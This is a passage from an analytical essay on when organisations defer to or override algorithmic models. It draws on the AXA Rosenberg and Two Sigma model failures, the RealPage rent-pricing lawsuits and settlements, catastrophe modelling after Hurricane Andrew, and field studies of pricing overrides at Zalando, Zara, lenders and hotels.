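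The returns did little to reveal the error either. Suppose a fault costs a portfolio 1% a year, and the portfolio's return normally differs from its benchmark by about 5% a year. After two years the fault has cost 2%, but a portfolio with no fault that matched its benchmark on average would still be at least 2% behind 39% of the time. The fault's cost would take about a century to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. AXA Rosenberg's error also went live four months before the quant sell-off of August 2007 and was still there during the financial crisis, so market volatility was a believable excuse for poor returns.

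Such a fault is much easier to find by comparing models with each other. When the AXA Rosenberg employee ran two versions of the Risk Model side by side, market movements affected both equally, so the remaining difference came from the code. Two Sigma's staff also caught the problem this way in 2023, when they noticed that Wu's forecasts were more closely correlated with other models' forecasts than they should have been. But usually only insiders can make these comparisons.

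Those insiders may lose a lot by reporting what they find. Rosenberg's income came partly from fees on money that clients might have withdrawn, and his reputation rested on the model. The orders include no reason for his secrecy, so both motives are guesses. His staff had less money at stake, as far as anyone knows, but he was their intellectual leader and they had worked with him for years. At Two Sigma, the alleged motive is Wu's bonus. The firm paid for forecasts that its other models couldn't make, and Wu, who supplied them, could also change the evidence that they were new.

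An insider who does speak up still needs someone with the power to act. At AXA Rosenberg, only Rosenberg and an informal "micro group" of trusted staff had full access to the model and its code. No one in the group had compliance duties. The firm told clients that an investment committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met, and when it approved the repair in September 2009, some of its members didn't know what they were approving. The London team made more progress than anyone else outside the group, probably because it could test the model itself and reported to someone other than Rosenberg. Even so, it took the team about eight months to get an answer, and for the last two, people it was talking to already knew the answer.

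Two Sigma's staff had already described the weakness, but they had no way to make the firm fix it.

### Trusting the model or trusting its owner

The research staff who kept quiet in July 2009 knew the model was wrong, but they deferred to Rosenberg. From outside the firm, this would have looked like deference to the model, because it went on choosing the portfolios and nobody interfered.

How people respond to learning that a model is wrong can show whether they were deferring to the model or to the person in charge of it. Those deferring to the model would stop relying on it, or at least start checking it, while those deferring to the person would wait for instructions. Better information about a model's accuracy should therefore help with the first kind of deference but may do nothing for the second. AXA Rosenberg's staff had excellent information from June onwards but didn't fix any portfolios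 for three months.

Both kinds played a part at AXA Rosenberg, at different times. For the first two years, the firm trusted a model whose code it had not properly checked, which is at least close to automation bias. After June 2009, the explanation is loyalty or obedience to the chairman. By the rough estimate above, most of the financial losses came in the first period, but the SEC's case was mainly about the second.

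Many people don't know whether they are deferring to a model or to the people who vouch for it. AXA Rosenberg's clients thought they were trusting a model, but they relied on a person to tell them whether it was working. Zillow's analysts were in a similar position when they complained about the overlays and the machine-learning team told them the amounts were correct.

The Two Sigma case, if the allegations are true, shows how a model's owner can create unearned trust in it. The firm approved models based on test evidence and used them more when they seemed to add something, as a careful user should. But Wu allegedly controlled both the models and part of the evidence. A good track record is a reason to defer to a model only if the person who benefits from the record can't alter it.

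### Are these just compliance failures?

A lawyer might reasonably say that these cases have little to do with models. AXA Rosenberg misled its clients and ignored its own rules, and Two Sigma left a database unlocked after staff had complained about it. People hid losses and inflated their bonuses long before quant funds existed, and regulators dealt with both firms under ordinary laws about honesty and supervision.

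For Two Sigma this is mostly right. To stop someone from altering an approved model, a firm needs to restrict access to the parameters and log changes. The person who checks the log doesn't have to understand the forecasts. This makes the four-year delay harder to excuse, but the case therefore offers little evidence about how hard it is to supervise a complicated model.

AXA Rosenberg is different because its ordinary rules depended on people who understood the model. The firm's policy required staff to report any breakdown in risk controls that caused a loss of $25,000 or could cause one of $100,000. The average affected portfolio lost about $350,000. But the rule could apply only after someone noticed the breakdown and worked out the loss. Only the micro group could readily do that, so if its leader wanted the breakdown kept quiet, a compliance officer would have had nothing to investigate.

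The SEC seems to have recognised this problem. It required the firm to put the research centre under the same controls as the rest of the firm, have the centre's director report to the chief executive, and set up an anonymous way for employees to report violations. It also required an independent compliance consultant who had expertise in quantitative investing or could hire someone who did. The firm couldn't dismiss the consultant unless both its board and the SEC's staff approved. Formal rules for reviewing models are meant to ensure that reviewers have the same mix of skill and independence before anything goes wrong.

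The model also contributed to the scale of the damage. Every AXA Rosenberg portfolio used it, so one coding error affected hundreds of portfolios at the same time and the process had no built-in second opinion. A stock-picker who misjudges the oil industry can hurt only his own clients, and a colleague may well disagree with him.

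## RealPage: rent-setting software that discouraged overrides

AXA Rosenberg used one model for all its clients, and RealPage, a Texas software company, similarly sold one pricing system to many landlords who were supposed to be competing. A landlord's staff could refuse the rents the system recommended, but the US Justice Department alleged that RealPage pushed them to accept. Unlike in the earlier cases, the landlords who followed the model may well have profited, while their tenants paid higher rents. Years later, many of the landlords paid to settle lawsuits.

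### From a recommendation to a rent

RealPage's software recommends daily rents for a landlord's available apartments. It forecasts how many apartments of each layout will be empty and how many people will want one, compares the building with its competitors, and adjusts for the individual apartment and the length of the lease. The law firm Lieff Cabraser (2022), which filed an early complaint on behalf of renters, described a system that collected landlords' data, allowed for differences between buildings and then applied a common formula.

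Some of this data was not public, including the rents that tenants of competing buildings had agreed to pay. RealPage's lawyer argued, in a statement reprinted in SalesTechStar's *RealPage Reaches Settlement with U.S. Department of Justice Regarding Revenue Management Software*, that these rents are typically lower than the advertised ones, so using them led to lower rents. The argument has some merit. A landlord who advertises $1,600 but gives a new tenant one month free collects an average of $1,467 a month over a year, and a model given only the advertised rent would recommend rents that are too high.

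But a landlord can use the same data to see that it doesn't need to compete so hard. When the Justice Department announced its lawsuit in August 2024, it cited a RealPage executive who had told a landlord that competitors' data could show when to raise a rent by $50 in a day instead of $10. Another landlord, praising the product, said, "That's classic price fixing".

Property managers could simply accept a recommendation, but according to the government's complaint, those who disagreed had to give a written reason, which a RealPage pricing adviser might review. The advisers also monitored landlords' compliance. A feature called auto-accept could put a recommendation into effect without anyone looking at it, as long as the change stayed within set limits.

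Such limits restrict each change but not necessarily the total. If the daily limit allows increases of 1%, the software can raise a $1,500 rent to $1,657 in ten days. A manager would probably have questioned a single increase of $157. To prevent this without daily checks, the landlord also needs a weekly or monthly limit.

### The right to refuse

RealPage (2024) replied that its customers set their own rents, have "100% discretion" over whether to follow a recommendation, and face no penalty for turning one down. It also said the software recommends decreases as well as increases, depending on each property's objectives.

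RealPage's customers, however, are landlords and management companies, and the person looking at the recommendation is usually an employee of one. Even if the company is free to refuse a recommendation, its head office may have told a building's manager to follow the software. So even if RealPage's statement is true, we can learn little from it about who had the authority to decide in the building.

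Suppose the software recommends $1,600 for an apartment. The manager knows the lift has been out of order for weeks, and thinks the apartment would stand empty for a month at that price but would rent today for $1,550. If she is right, the landlord would collect $17,600 over the next year at the recommended rent and $18,600 at hers, so overriding the software would earn the landlord $1,000 more.

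The manager gets none of the $1,000, but she has to write the explanation and perhaps argue with an adviser. If she is right and the apartment rents at once, nobody can tell whether it would also have rented at $1,600, and she may look as if she gave away $50 a month. If she accepts and the apartment stays empty, she can say she followed the recommendation. If the landlord also tied her bonus to her acceptance rate, she would have almost no reason to refuse. She has what Aghion and Tirole called formal authority, but in practice the software sets most of her rents, even if she never comes to trust it. Experiments on defaults and effort show that even a small obstacle can be enough to deter people.

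The two sides disagree widely about how often staff rejected the software's prices. In their complaint, the renters said RealPage told landlords that they must accept its prices at least 80% of the time to get the best results, and they called the process for rejecting them "onerous". The attorney general of Washington, D.C., Brian Schwalb, claimed that landlords there followed the suggested rents more than 90% of the time, according to Multifamily Dive. RealPage says users of two of its products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, accepted fewer than 50% of recommendations for new leases.

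These figures don't necessarily contradict each other. The 80% was a target, Schwalb's claim concerned one city, and RealPage's figure left out renewals and its third product, Lease Rent Options. The figures also depend on whether a rent $5 away from the recommendation counts as a refusal.

Even an exact acceptance rate would be a poor measure of the software's influence. Suppose a manager would have charged $1,500 for each of ten apartments, and the software recommends $1,600. She accepts four recommendations and sets the other six rents at $1,590. Her acceptance rate is 40%, but her average rent is $1,594, so the software has moved her 94% of the way to its price. Another manager, who would have chosen $1,600 anyway, accepts all ten, and the software has not changed the rents. RealPage's figure of less than 50% does show that many managers did not accept recommendations automatically. But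 measuring how much authority they had would require knowing what they would have charged without the recommendation, and neither side's figures include that.

### Why a seller of software would want fewer overrides

A landlord with a good pricing model has an innocent reason to discourage overrides, which is to stop nervous managers from cutting the rent whenever an apartment has been empty for a week.

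The other reason is that overrides can undermine coordination. If all the landlords in a neighbourhood charge high rents, each can gain by charging slightly less and filling its empty apartments with its rivals' tenants. A manager who cuts the rent to fill an apartment is doing this, even if she has never thought about the rivals. The renters' complaint alleged that RealPage stressed the need for "discipline" among landlords, and *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argued that making overrides burdensome helps to keep prices high.

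Both reasons lead to the same design, so the written justifications and the advisers don't prove that anyone was fixing prices. An override that the software company considers a mistake can still be good business for the landlord and ordinary competition for the tenant. In the example of the broken lift, both landlord and tenant would have been better off if the manager had refused.

### What happened to rents and vacancies

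The most detailed evidence comes from Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They identified by hand which management companies had adopted pricing software, and combined this with the rents and occupancy of individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Companies with the software responded faster to the market, charging lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, markets where more landlords used the software also had lower occupancy on average in recoveries.

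A landlord acting alone might do all of this by pricing better. To test for coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters choose between buildings and compared two models of landlords' behaviour. In one, each landlord maximises its own profit. In the other, landlords with the same software maximise their joint profit. Each model implies a different cost of supplying each apartment, and the models are judged by how believable those costs are. The joint-profit model did better, and it implied that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year.

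The result depends on how landlords without the software behave. In a 2023 version of the study, the test favoured coordination only if those landlords were assumed to price efficiently, but Calder-Wang and Kim themselves thought them somewhat unsophisticated. The data also end in 2019, before most of the period the lawsuits cover. Landlords who share information may also charge similar, higher rents without agreeing to anything. Calder-Wang, Igami and two colleagues try to separate the effect of better information from that of collusion in a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).

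In an article published by PYMNTS, economist Froeb, mathematician Tschantz and law professor Sokol suggest that the $25 could reflect nearly full buildings rather than little coordination. A nearly full building can't take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so it puts little pressure on the rival to keep rents down. Landlords therefore have less to gain from coordinating, and even full coordination would raise rents only a little.

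In their brief, the White House economists put the cost higher, at $70 a month for each affected renter and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. Their method, described in the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), starts from two estimates by Calder-Wang and Kim. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 4.8% of its renters, mostly to other buildings. If all buildings do so, they lose only about 1.9%, because renters have fewer places to go. The economists assumed that the loss falls in a straight line from 4.8% to 1.9% as more apartments use the software.

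In the standard theory, a landlord maximizes profit by charging a rent of c × ε / (ε − 1), where c is the cost of letting one more apartment and ε is the percentage of renters lost for each 1% increase in rent. The table applies this formula to an apartment with a hypothetical cost of $1,200 a month.

| Share of apartments using the software | Renters lost per 1% increase | Most profitable rent | Extra rent from coordination |
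|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.79% | $1,517 | $0 |
| 10% | 4.50% | $1,542 | $26 |
| 25% | 4.08% | $1,590 | $74 |
| 50% | 3.36% | $1,708 | $192 |

White House economists estimated that nearly a quarter of multifamily apartments nationally used the software, and the third row is close to their figure of $70. The extra rent grows faster than the share of apartments using the software, so in this calculation a city where half the apartments use it has a much bigger problem than two cities where a quarter do.

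But the calculation estimates what coordination would cost if the users coordinated fully, and it isn't evidence that they did. According to the appendix, its estimates of renters' sensitivity also don't change as rents rise. Renters probably become more sensitive, which would make the true cost lower. The brief took its key figures from Calder-Wang and Kim, so it doesn't independently support their result. RealPage complained to Axios, in *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024), that the economists had never contacted it. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which opposed a proposed ban in Portland, said that the tools make competitive markets more efficient and that a housing shortage is the real cause of high rents. A shortage could well explain most of the rise in rents, but it wouldn't rule out an extra $25 or $70 from coordination.

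RealPage says that buildings using its software consistently have fewer vacancies than the national average. That comparison is weak because large, professionally run buildings might have fewer vacancies anyway. It is also compatible with Calder-Wang and Kim's finding of lower occupancy in recoveries, since a building can have fewer vacancies than average but more than it would have had without the software.

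The $25 figure is probably the better guide, because it comes from a study that at least tested for coordination instead of assuming it. Both numbers compare coordinated rents with independent ones, so neither measures the cost of deference. Nobody has published a comparison of the rents managers accepted with the rents they would have set themselves.

### A loss that doesn't appear in the landlord's accounts

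Zillow's overpayments showed up as losses in its accounts within months. But a landlord that charges too much because its competitors do the same earns more, so its accounts would make a faulty pricing model look like it works.

RealPage advertises in *Make The Most Of Your Inventory with AI Revenue Management* that its customers outperform the market by 2% to 4%, which would be $30 to $60 a month on a rent of $1,500. This is a marketing claim, and some of any gain could come from filling apartments faster rather than from higher rents. But if the claim is even roughly right, a landlord had good reason to tell its staff to follow the software, and this wouldn't be automation bias, because the landlord's profits justified its trust in the model.

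This also limits how much an override can help tenants. An employer has a reason to listen to a manager who says an apartment will stay empty, but not to one who says people in the neighbourhood can't afford the rent, unless they leave. More overrides would not always have helped tenants, either. In a downturn, the software cut rents faster than landlords without it did, so a manager who held out for last year's rent would have kept a tenant's costs up.

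### The settlements

After the news organisation ProPublica investigated the software in October 2022, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. The renters' cases ended up in a federal court in Tennessee, where the landlords' right to reject the software's rents became part of the argument. Courts automatically condemn plain price-fixing between competitors, but in other cases they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) reports that the court chose the second test, which is harder for renters to meet. Its reasons included that landlords had not fully delegated pricing to the algorithm and that nothing enforced the alleged scheme. A landlord can therefore benefit in court from a right to override that its staff seldom use. In another pricing-algorithm case, a federal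 judge allowed a claim of automatic illegality to go ahead, according to Morrison Foerster's *Information Sharing, Pricing Algorithms, and Antitrust Liability*.

The landlords settled in two main batches. Rico (2025) reported that Greystar, the country's largest landlord, would pay $50 million and that 25 other companies would bring the total to more than $141 million. In May 2026, eleven more firms agreed to pay $218 million and stop using nonpublic data to help set rents, according to Bisnow's *Landlords Agree To Pay $218M To Settle Price-Fixing Claims*. On 15 October 2026 the court approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000, according to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation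 (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants.

The sum is large but much smaller than the estimated effect on rents. At $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments, it equals less than four months of extra rent, while the settlements cover leases over about seven years. By the White House figure, it equals about five weeks. Not every landlord who used the software was a defendant, and those who were defendants also had to pay lawyers and, in some cases, state governments. Still, if either estimate is close, the landlords as a group probably gained more from the software than they paid out.

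In January 2025 the Justice Department added six landlords, who together operated more than 1.3 million apartments, to its case against RealPage. On 24 November 2025 it announced a settlement with RealPage that included no damages or admission of wrongdoing and still needed a judge's approval, Fortune (2025) reported. According to ProPublica, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' shared, competitively sensitive data to recommend rents, and to stop collecting such data through market surveys. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

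A judge gave final approval to Greystar's separate settlement with the Justice Department on 2 March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). LivCor, a Blackstone company, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and two landlords settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) said the renters' settlement was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

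Lawmakers have mostly targeted the software or its data. San Francisco passed an ordinance against the software in September 2024, and RealPage pointed out that customers could remove competitors' nonpublic data from the calculation. Philadelphia has also restricted such software, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M*, and New York and California did so in 2025. RealPage has challenged New York's law in court, as well as a Berkeley ordinance that it called an unconstitutional ban on "lawful speech".

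Removing the shared data makes it harder for the software to coordinate rents, but managers may still have to justify rejecting a recommendation and not accepting one. California's law comes closer to addressing this, because it also forbids coercing anyone into adopting a price that a shared algorithm recommends. That should cover a threat to cut off a landlord who refuses too often, but probably not a requirement to justify an override on a form that takes ten minutes to fill in.

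## When staff overrule the model: Hurricane Andrew and the field studies

Zillow lost money after automatic additions overrode its analysts. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992, by contrast, most American insurers had never used a model that could have shown them the risk. The storm cost insurers $15.5 billion and made 11 of them insolvent, according to Verisk's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*. Researchers have studied companies where staff regularly overrule a model and found that some overrides lose money while others make it.

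### Pricing hurricanes from memory

Before Andrew, many insurers relied on their past losses and their underwriters' judgment, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). Hurricane Hugo had cost them about $4 billion in South Carolina in 1989, and PropertyCasualty360 (2012) reported that the industry based its worst case for Florida on those losses. But Hugo's strongest winds had come ashore in a thinly populated area. Even after Hugo, the industry thought a hurricane anywhere on the coast could cost it $7 billion at most, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016).

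Experience is a poor guide to rare events because most people have never experienced one. Before Andrew, Florida had gone 17 years without a major hurricane. If a storm as costly as Andrew comes once every 30 years on average, about half of all 20-year records will contain no such storm. An insurer that set its prices from one of those records would charge far too little.

Clark explains in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today* that insurers also used the premiums they collected to estimate their potential hurricane losses. This method hides underpricing. If an insurer charges half of what it should, its premiums make the risk look half as big as it is. Business Insurance's *Cat models moved from sidelines to central underwriting position* reports that developers had been building heavily in the area that Andrew hit, and that insurers had not kept close track of the construction.

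A catastrophe model starts from the insured buildings and simulates storms that could hit them. It generates thousands of years of imaginary hurricanes with realistic frequencies, paths and strengths. For each storm, it estimates the wind at every building and the share of the building's value that the wind would destroy. Then it applies the policy's terms. If a storm destroys 15% of a $100,000 house and the owner must pay the first $1,000, the insurer pays $14,000.

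Adding up these payments gives the insurer's total loss for each simulated year. The average across all years shows what the insurer must charge to cover its claims. The worst years show how much money it needs in reserve or how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. If the software simulates 10,000 years, the insurer can expect a loss as bad as the hundredth-worst about once a century.

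### The fax that AIR's clients did not believe

In 1987, Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR), which sold the first catastrophe model. By 1992 it had about 30 clients, but much of the industry did not use the model, according to Johnson's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017). About four hours after Andrew came ashore, AIR faxed its clients to say that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. "Nobody believed it, not even our own clients," Clark said in Intelligent Insurer's *Karen Clark interview the vital development of cat risk models*. One client bet her £5 that the storm would cost no more than $6 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022). The industry took between six and nine months to accept the true figure.

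AIR's estimate was 16% too low, and the industry's supposed maximum was 55% too low. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, describe the $13 billion estimate as the most the storm might cost. If so, the model's worst case was also too low. Most accounts of the episode come from Clark or from companies that sell models, but the two errors differ so much that any bias in these sources hardly affects the comparison.

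The insurers made their mistake in the years before the storm, when they decided what to charge, how many houses to cover in Florida and how much reinsurance to buy. Believing the fax would not have saved any of them, because the storm had already done its damage. With better estimates in those earlier years, they could have charged more or covered fewer houses, and passed some of the loss to reinsurers. The wind would still have destroyed the same houses, so ignoring the model explains some of the insolvencies but not the $15.5 billion in losses. It is hard to say how many of the 11 insurers would have survived with better estimates.

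Whether this was algorithm aversion is also debatable. Most insurers had never compared the model's estimates with their own, and the model had not yet been proven on a storm this costly. But insurers could have seen the danger without a computer. In November 1992, Clark pointed out in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was about as intense as Hugo, and said it was far from the "Big One". Anyone who had imagined Hugo hitting a crowded part of Florida would have expected a much larger bill.

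Insurers then began to rely much more on the models. Reinsurers, which had asked only for premiums by state and type of insurance, began to ask for details of what their clients covered, and rating agencies wanted to see model results. Catastrophe models are now part of decisions throughout insurance companies, and "some might argue, too integrated", according to Insurance & Technology's *Catastrophe Modelers Credit Hurricane Andrew with Jump-Starting Business*. Insurers had a strong reason to take the models seriously after one good estimate, but it was weak evidence that the models would be right about the next storm.

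### What happened when Zalando ignored its managers

The best evidence about everyday overrides comes from two randomised experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). An algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, each responsible for one kind of clothing, can override it only to lower the price, and their discount then applies in every country.

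The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Zalando's software predicted how each manager's override would change the profit margin, and the researchers selected the half with the worst predictions. For 15 days, without telling the managers, the company ignored those overrides for a random selection of products and applied them to the rest. Ignoring them raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because these products were making very little profit before.

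The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, the company ignored all overrides in the treatment group. Among products that managers had tried to mark down, prices rose 14% and revenue fell 38%, but profit did not change by a statistically significant amount.

This average combines overrides of very different quality. Profit fell when Zalando ignored the half its software ranked as better, and seems to have risen when it ignored the worse half, though the rise was not statistically significant. A company that looked only at the average might have concluded that its managers made no difference.

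The managers knew about new fashions that had not yet shown up in the sales data. Their weakness was setting the same discount in every country. If a jacket sells badly in Spain and well in Sweden, a 30% discount may make sense in Spain but needlessly reduces revenue in Sweden. Zalando also handicaps the algorithm by limiting how much it can change a price in a week. Huelden and colleagues think some of the best overrides worked because a manager went beyond those limits and the software's forecast also supported the change.

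Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, although random assignment makes it harder for their preferences to affect the result. The two-week duration is probably a bigger problem, because ignoring the discounts left many more clothes unsold, and the study may have ended too soon to show what it cost to get rid of them.

### Why Zara's managers cut prices

In 2008, the Spanish clothing chain Zara tested a model that recommended clearance prices in two countries, and the model raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it elsewhere but let each country's manager make the final decision. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven sales seasons and up to 84 countries. In the winter of 2010, managers followed the recommended price 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% where a franchise did.

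The median recommendation that winter was to leave the price alone, while the managers' median decision was to cut it by 20%. Their pay depended on revenue, which the model was also designed to maximise, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain the difference. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the managers were still using an old rule of thumb, which was to cut the price of anything that would not sell out by the end of the sale.

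That rule can cost money. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and could sell 70 of them at $50 or all of them at $30. Selling 70 brings in $3,500, while selling all 100 brings in only $3,000. A manager would see 30 unsold coats but not the $500 lost by cutting the price to sell them all.

The data fit this explanation. For every extra week a product would take to sell out, managers in the countries with Zara-owned shops were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to reject the recommendation. When they had more prices to set, these managers also rejected more recommendations, while franchise managers rejected slightly fewer.

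Zara changed what the managers saw on the screen. Adding a measure of revenue had no clear effect. A year later, it added each manager's own result from the year before, and franchise managers' agreement with the model rose by 9.5 percentage points compared with the others. Agreement rose by 15 points among the quarter of managers who had followed the model least, and fell by 5 among the quarter who had followed it most. Part of that difference is probably chance, because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average.

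Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not estimate how much the overrides cost. Revenue and agreement with the model both improved between 2010 and 2013, but the company introduced each change everywhere at once, so the improvements may have had other causes.

### What the override replaces

Whether an override helps also depends on how good the original price was. Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin, in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, examined 2.1 million car loans that an American lender approved from 2009 onwards. The lender set a list rate for each loan, and the dealer could negotiate a different rate with the borrower, within limits. On loans without a manufacturer's subsidy, dealers changed the rate 60% of the time.

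To judge the dealers, the researchers estimated how likely each borrower was to accept a loan at different rates. They then calculated the profit that other ways of setting the rate would have produced.

| Loans | Who set the rate | Average profit per approved loan |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period | The lender alone, at its list rates | $2,632 (estimated) |
| Whole period | Dealers, starting from the list rates | $2,888 |
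| Last 12 months | Dealers, starting from the list rates | $2,626 |
| Last 12 months | A model that maximised expected profit | $3,150 (estimated) |
| Last 12 months | Dealers, starting from the model's rates | $3,167 (estimated) |

Dealers added $256 per loan to the lender's list rates but would have added only $17 to the model's rates. The value of their knowledge of customers therefore depended on the price they started from. In Columbia Business School's *Dealing data*, Phillips says that local negotiators add a lot when a company doesn't have "very intelligently set prices to begin with".

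No borrower received the model's rates, so the last two figures are less certain than the others. The model also set those rates using the same kind of demand estimates that the researchers used to judge them, which probably makes the rates look somewhat better than they are. Central control alone isn't enough to produce the best rates, either. Phillips and colleagues also studied an online lender that didn't allow negotiation, and estimated that better rates would have raised its profit by 38%.

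The dealers' aims differed from the lender's, because a dealer keeps the difference between the borrower's rate and the lender's rate but has less reason to care whether the borrower repays. Dealers cut the rates of the riskiest borrowers by an average of 0.9 percentage points, and total profit on that group would have been about 2% higher at the list rates. The extra profit on other loans did not benefit customers. Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues (2020), in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation*, found that dealers' contracts reward them for raising the price of loans, and that many buyers pay less attention to finance charges than to the price of the car.

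### Hotel managers who left the old price in place

A manager can also overrule a model by leaving the old price in place. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023; published in *Management Science*, January 2026) examines almost 6 million daily room prices at nine hotels. The recommended price for a room on a particular date changed about once a week, but managers changed the price only once every 35 days. When managers in the main sample did change a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time.

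Garcia and colleagues built a model of managers who must spend time and effort to change a price, and fitted it to the data. They estimated that the managers could have had better information about the right price than the algorithm had, but seldom made the effort to use it. The existing arrangement avoided only 1% to 3% of the profit that would have been lost to bad prices if prices had never changed. Letting the algorithm set prices would have avoided 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About four-fifths of the improvement would have come from changing prices more often.

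The study also suggests that the advice was worse because managers could ignore it. The company that supplied the algorithm wanted managers to act on its recommendations, and they were more likely to act on a big change than a small one. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the company exaggerated its recommended changes by about 20%. Managers seem to have noticed, because when they set a price by hand, they moved it only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. But when they changed a price, they usually copied the recommendation exactly.

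The researchers could not see inside the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers behaved. Their result also depends on how much effort it takes managers to think about a price. If it took little enough effort, the same mathematical model implies that the hotels should keep the managers in charge.

### Forecasts, spare parts and job applicants

Staff override forecasts as well as prices. In many companies, software forecasts how much of a product customers will buy, and planners then adjust the forecast. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, looked at more than 60,000 forecasts in four companies and concluded that planners adjusted them too much.

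Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* that planners were much less likely to improve a forecast by raising it than by lowering it. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests the planners were too optimistic. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite the same research as evidence that only large adjustments help. This makes sense, because a planner who raises a forecast by half probably knows about something specific, such as a promotion, while one who raises it by 2% may just be tinkering.

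Other studies are less favourable to staff. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced its profits when they overrode its decision software. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) found much the same about recruitment at 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often chose low scorers over high scorers hired employees who left sooner, though length of stay is only one sign of a good choice.

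An experiment at a company that sells aluminium helps explain these results. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used past sales to model how each salesperson normally set prices, then showed salespeople the price from their own model during new sales, and profits rose. The models were based entirely on the salespeople's past decisions and used less information about each customer than the salespeople had, but they applied each person's rules more consistently.

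### Information and noise

When an analyst changes a model's price for a house, she may be adding information the model lacks, such as a smell of damp. She may also be adding noise, or variation unrelated to the house, as when she values the same house lower on a bad day. An override improves the price only if the information helps more than the noise hurts.

Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5%, and the analyst's have a standard deviation of 8% and are unrelated to the model's. If she replaces the model's price with her own, the error rises from 5% to 8%. But if the company takes a weighted average of the two prices, some of the errors cancel out. With a weight of w on her price, the error of the average is √((1 − w)² × 5² + w² × 8²). This is smallest when w is 25 / (25 + 64), or 28%, which gives an error of 4.2%. So a person who is clearly less accurate than the model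 can still improve its prices, as long as the company averages the two prices instead of using hers alone.

This works less well if she and the model make the same mistakes. They may rely on the same recent sales, or she may look at the model's price before setting her own. It also works less well if she has another aim, such as earning a bonus for every house the company buys. The table shows how much difference this makes. The model's error on its own is 5%.

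| The analyst's errors | Error if her price replaces the model's | Error if her price gets 28% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model's | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Partly the same as the model's (a correlation of 0.5) | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| Unrelated, but her prices are 10% too high on average | 12.8% | 5.1% |

In the last two rows, the company would do better to ignore her. With shared errors, even giving her the best possible weight, about 10%, would reduce the error only to 4.9%. The company can't tell which row it is in without records of past prices, and it won't have those if it keeps only the final price.

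Giving the analyst's estimate a fixed weight is still crude, because she has special knowledge of only some houses. Suppose one house in ten has a hidden defect. The model's typical error is 15% on those houses and 1.7% on the rest, which comes to 5% overall. The analyst's error is 8% on every house. If she overrides the model on all of them, the overall error is 8%. If she overrides it only where she finds a defect, the overall error falls to 3%, because those are the houses where the model's error is larger than hers.

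The analyst valued the damp house at $370,000, against the model's $400,000. She had a builder's quote for half of the difference and only a hunch for the other half. The model didn't include the quoted repair, so the company should subtract all $15,000 of it. If the company gives the hunch a weight of 28%, it subtracts another $4,200 and offers $380,800. That is close to the $385,000 it would have offered under a rule that let her change the price only for documented reasons.

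### Which overrides tend to help

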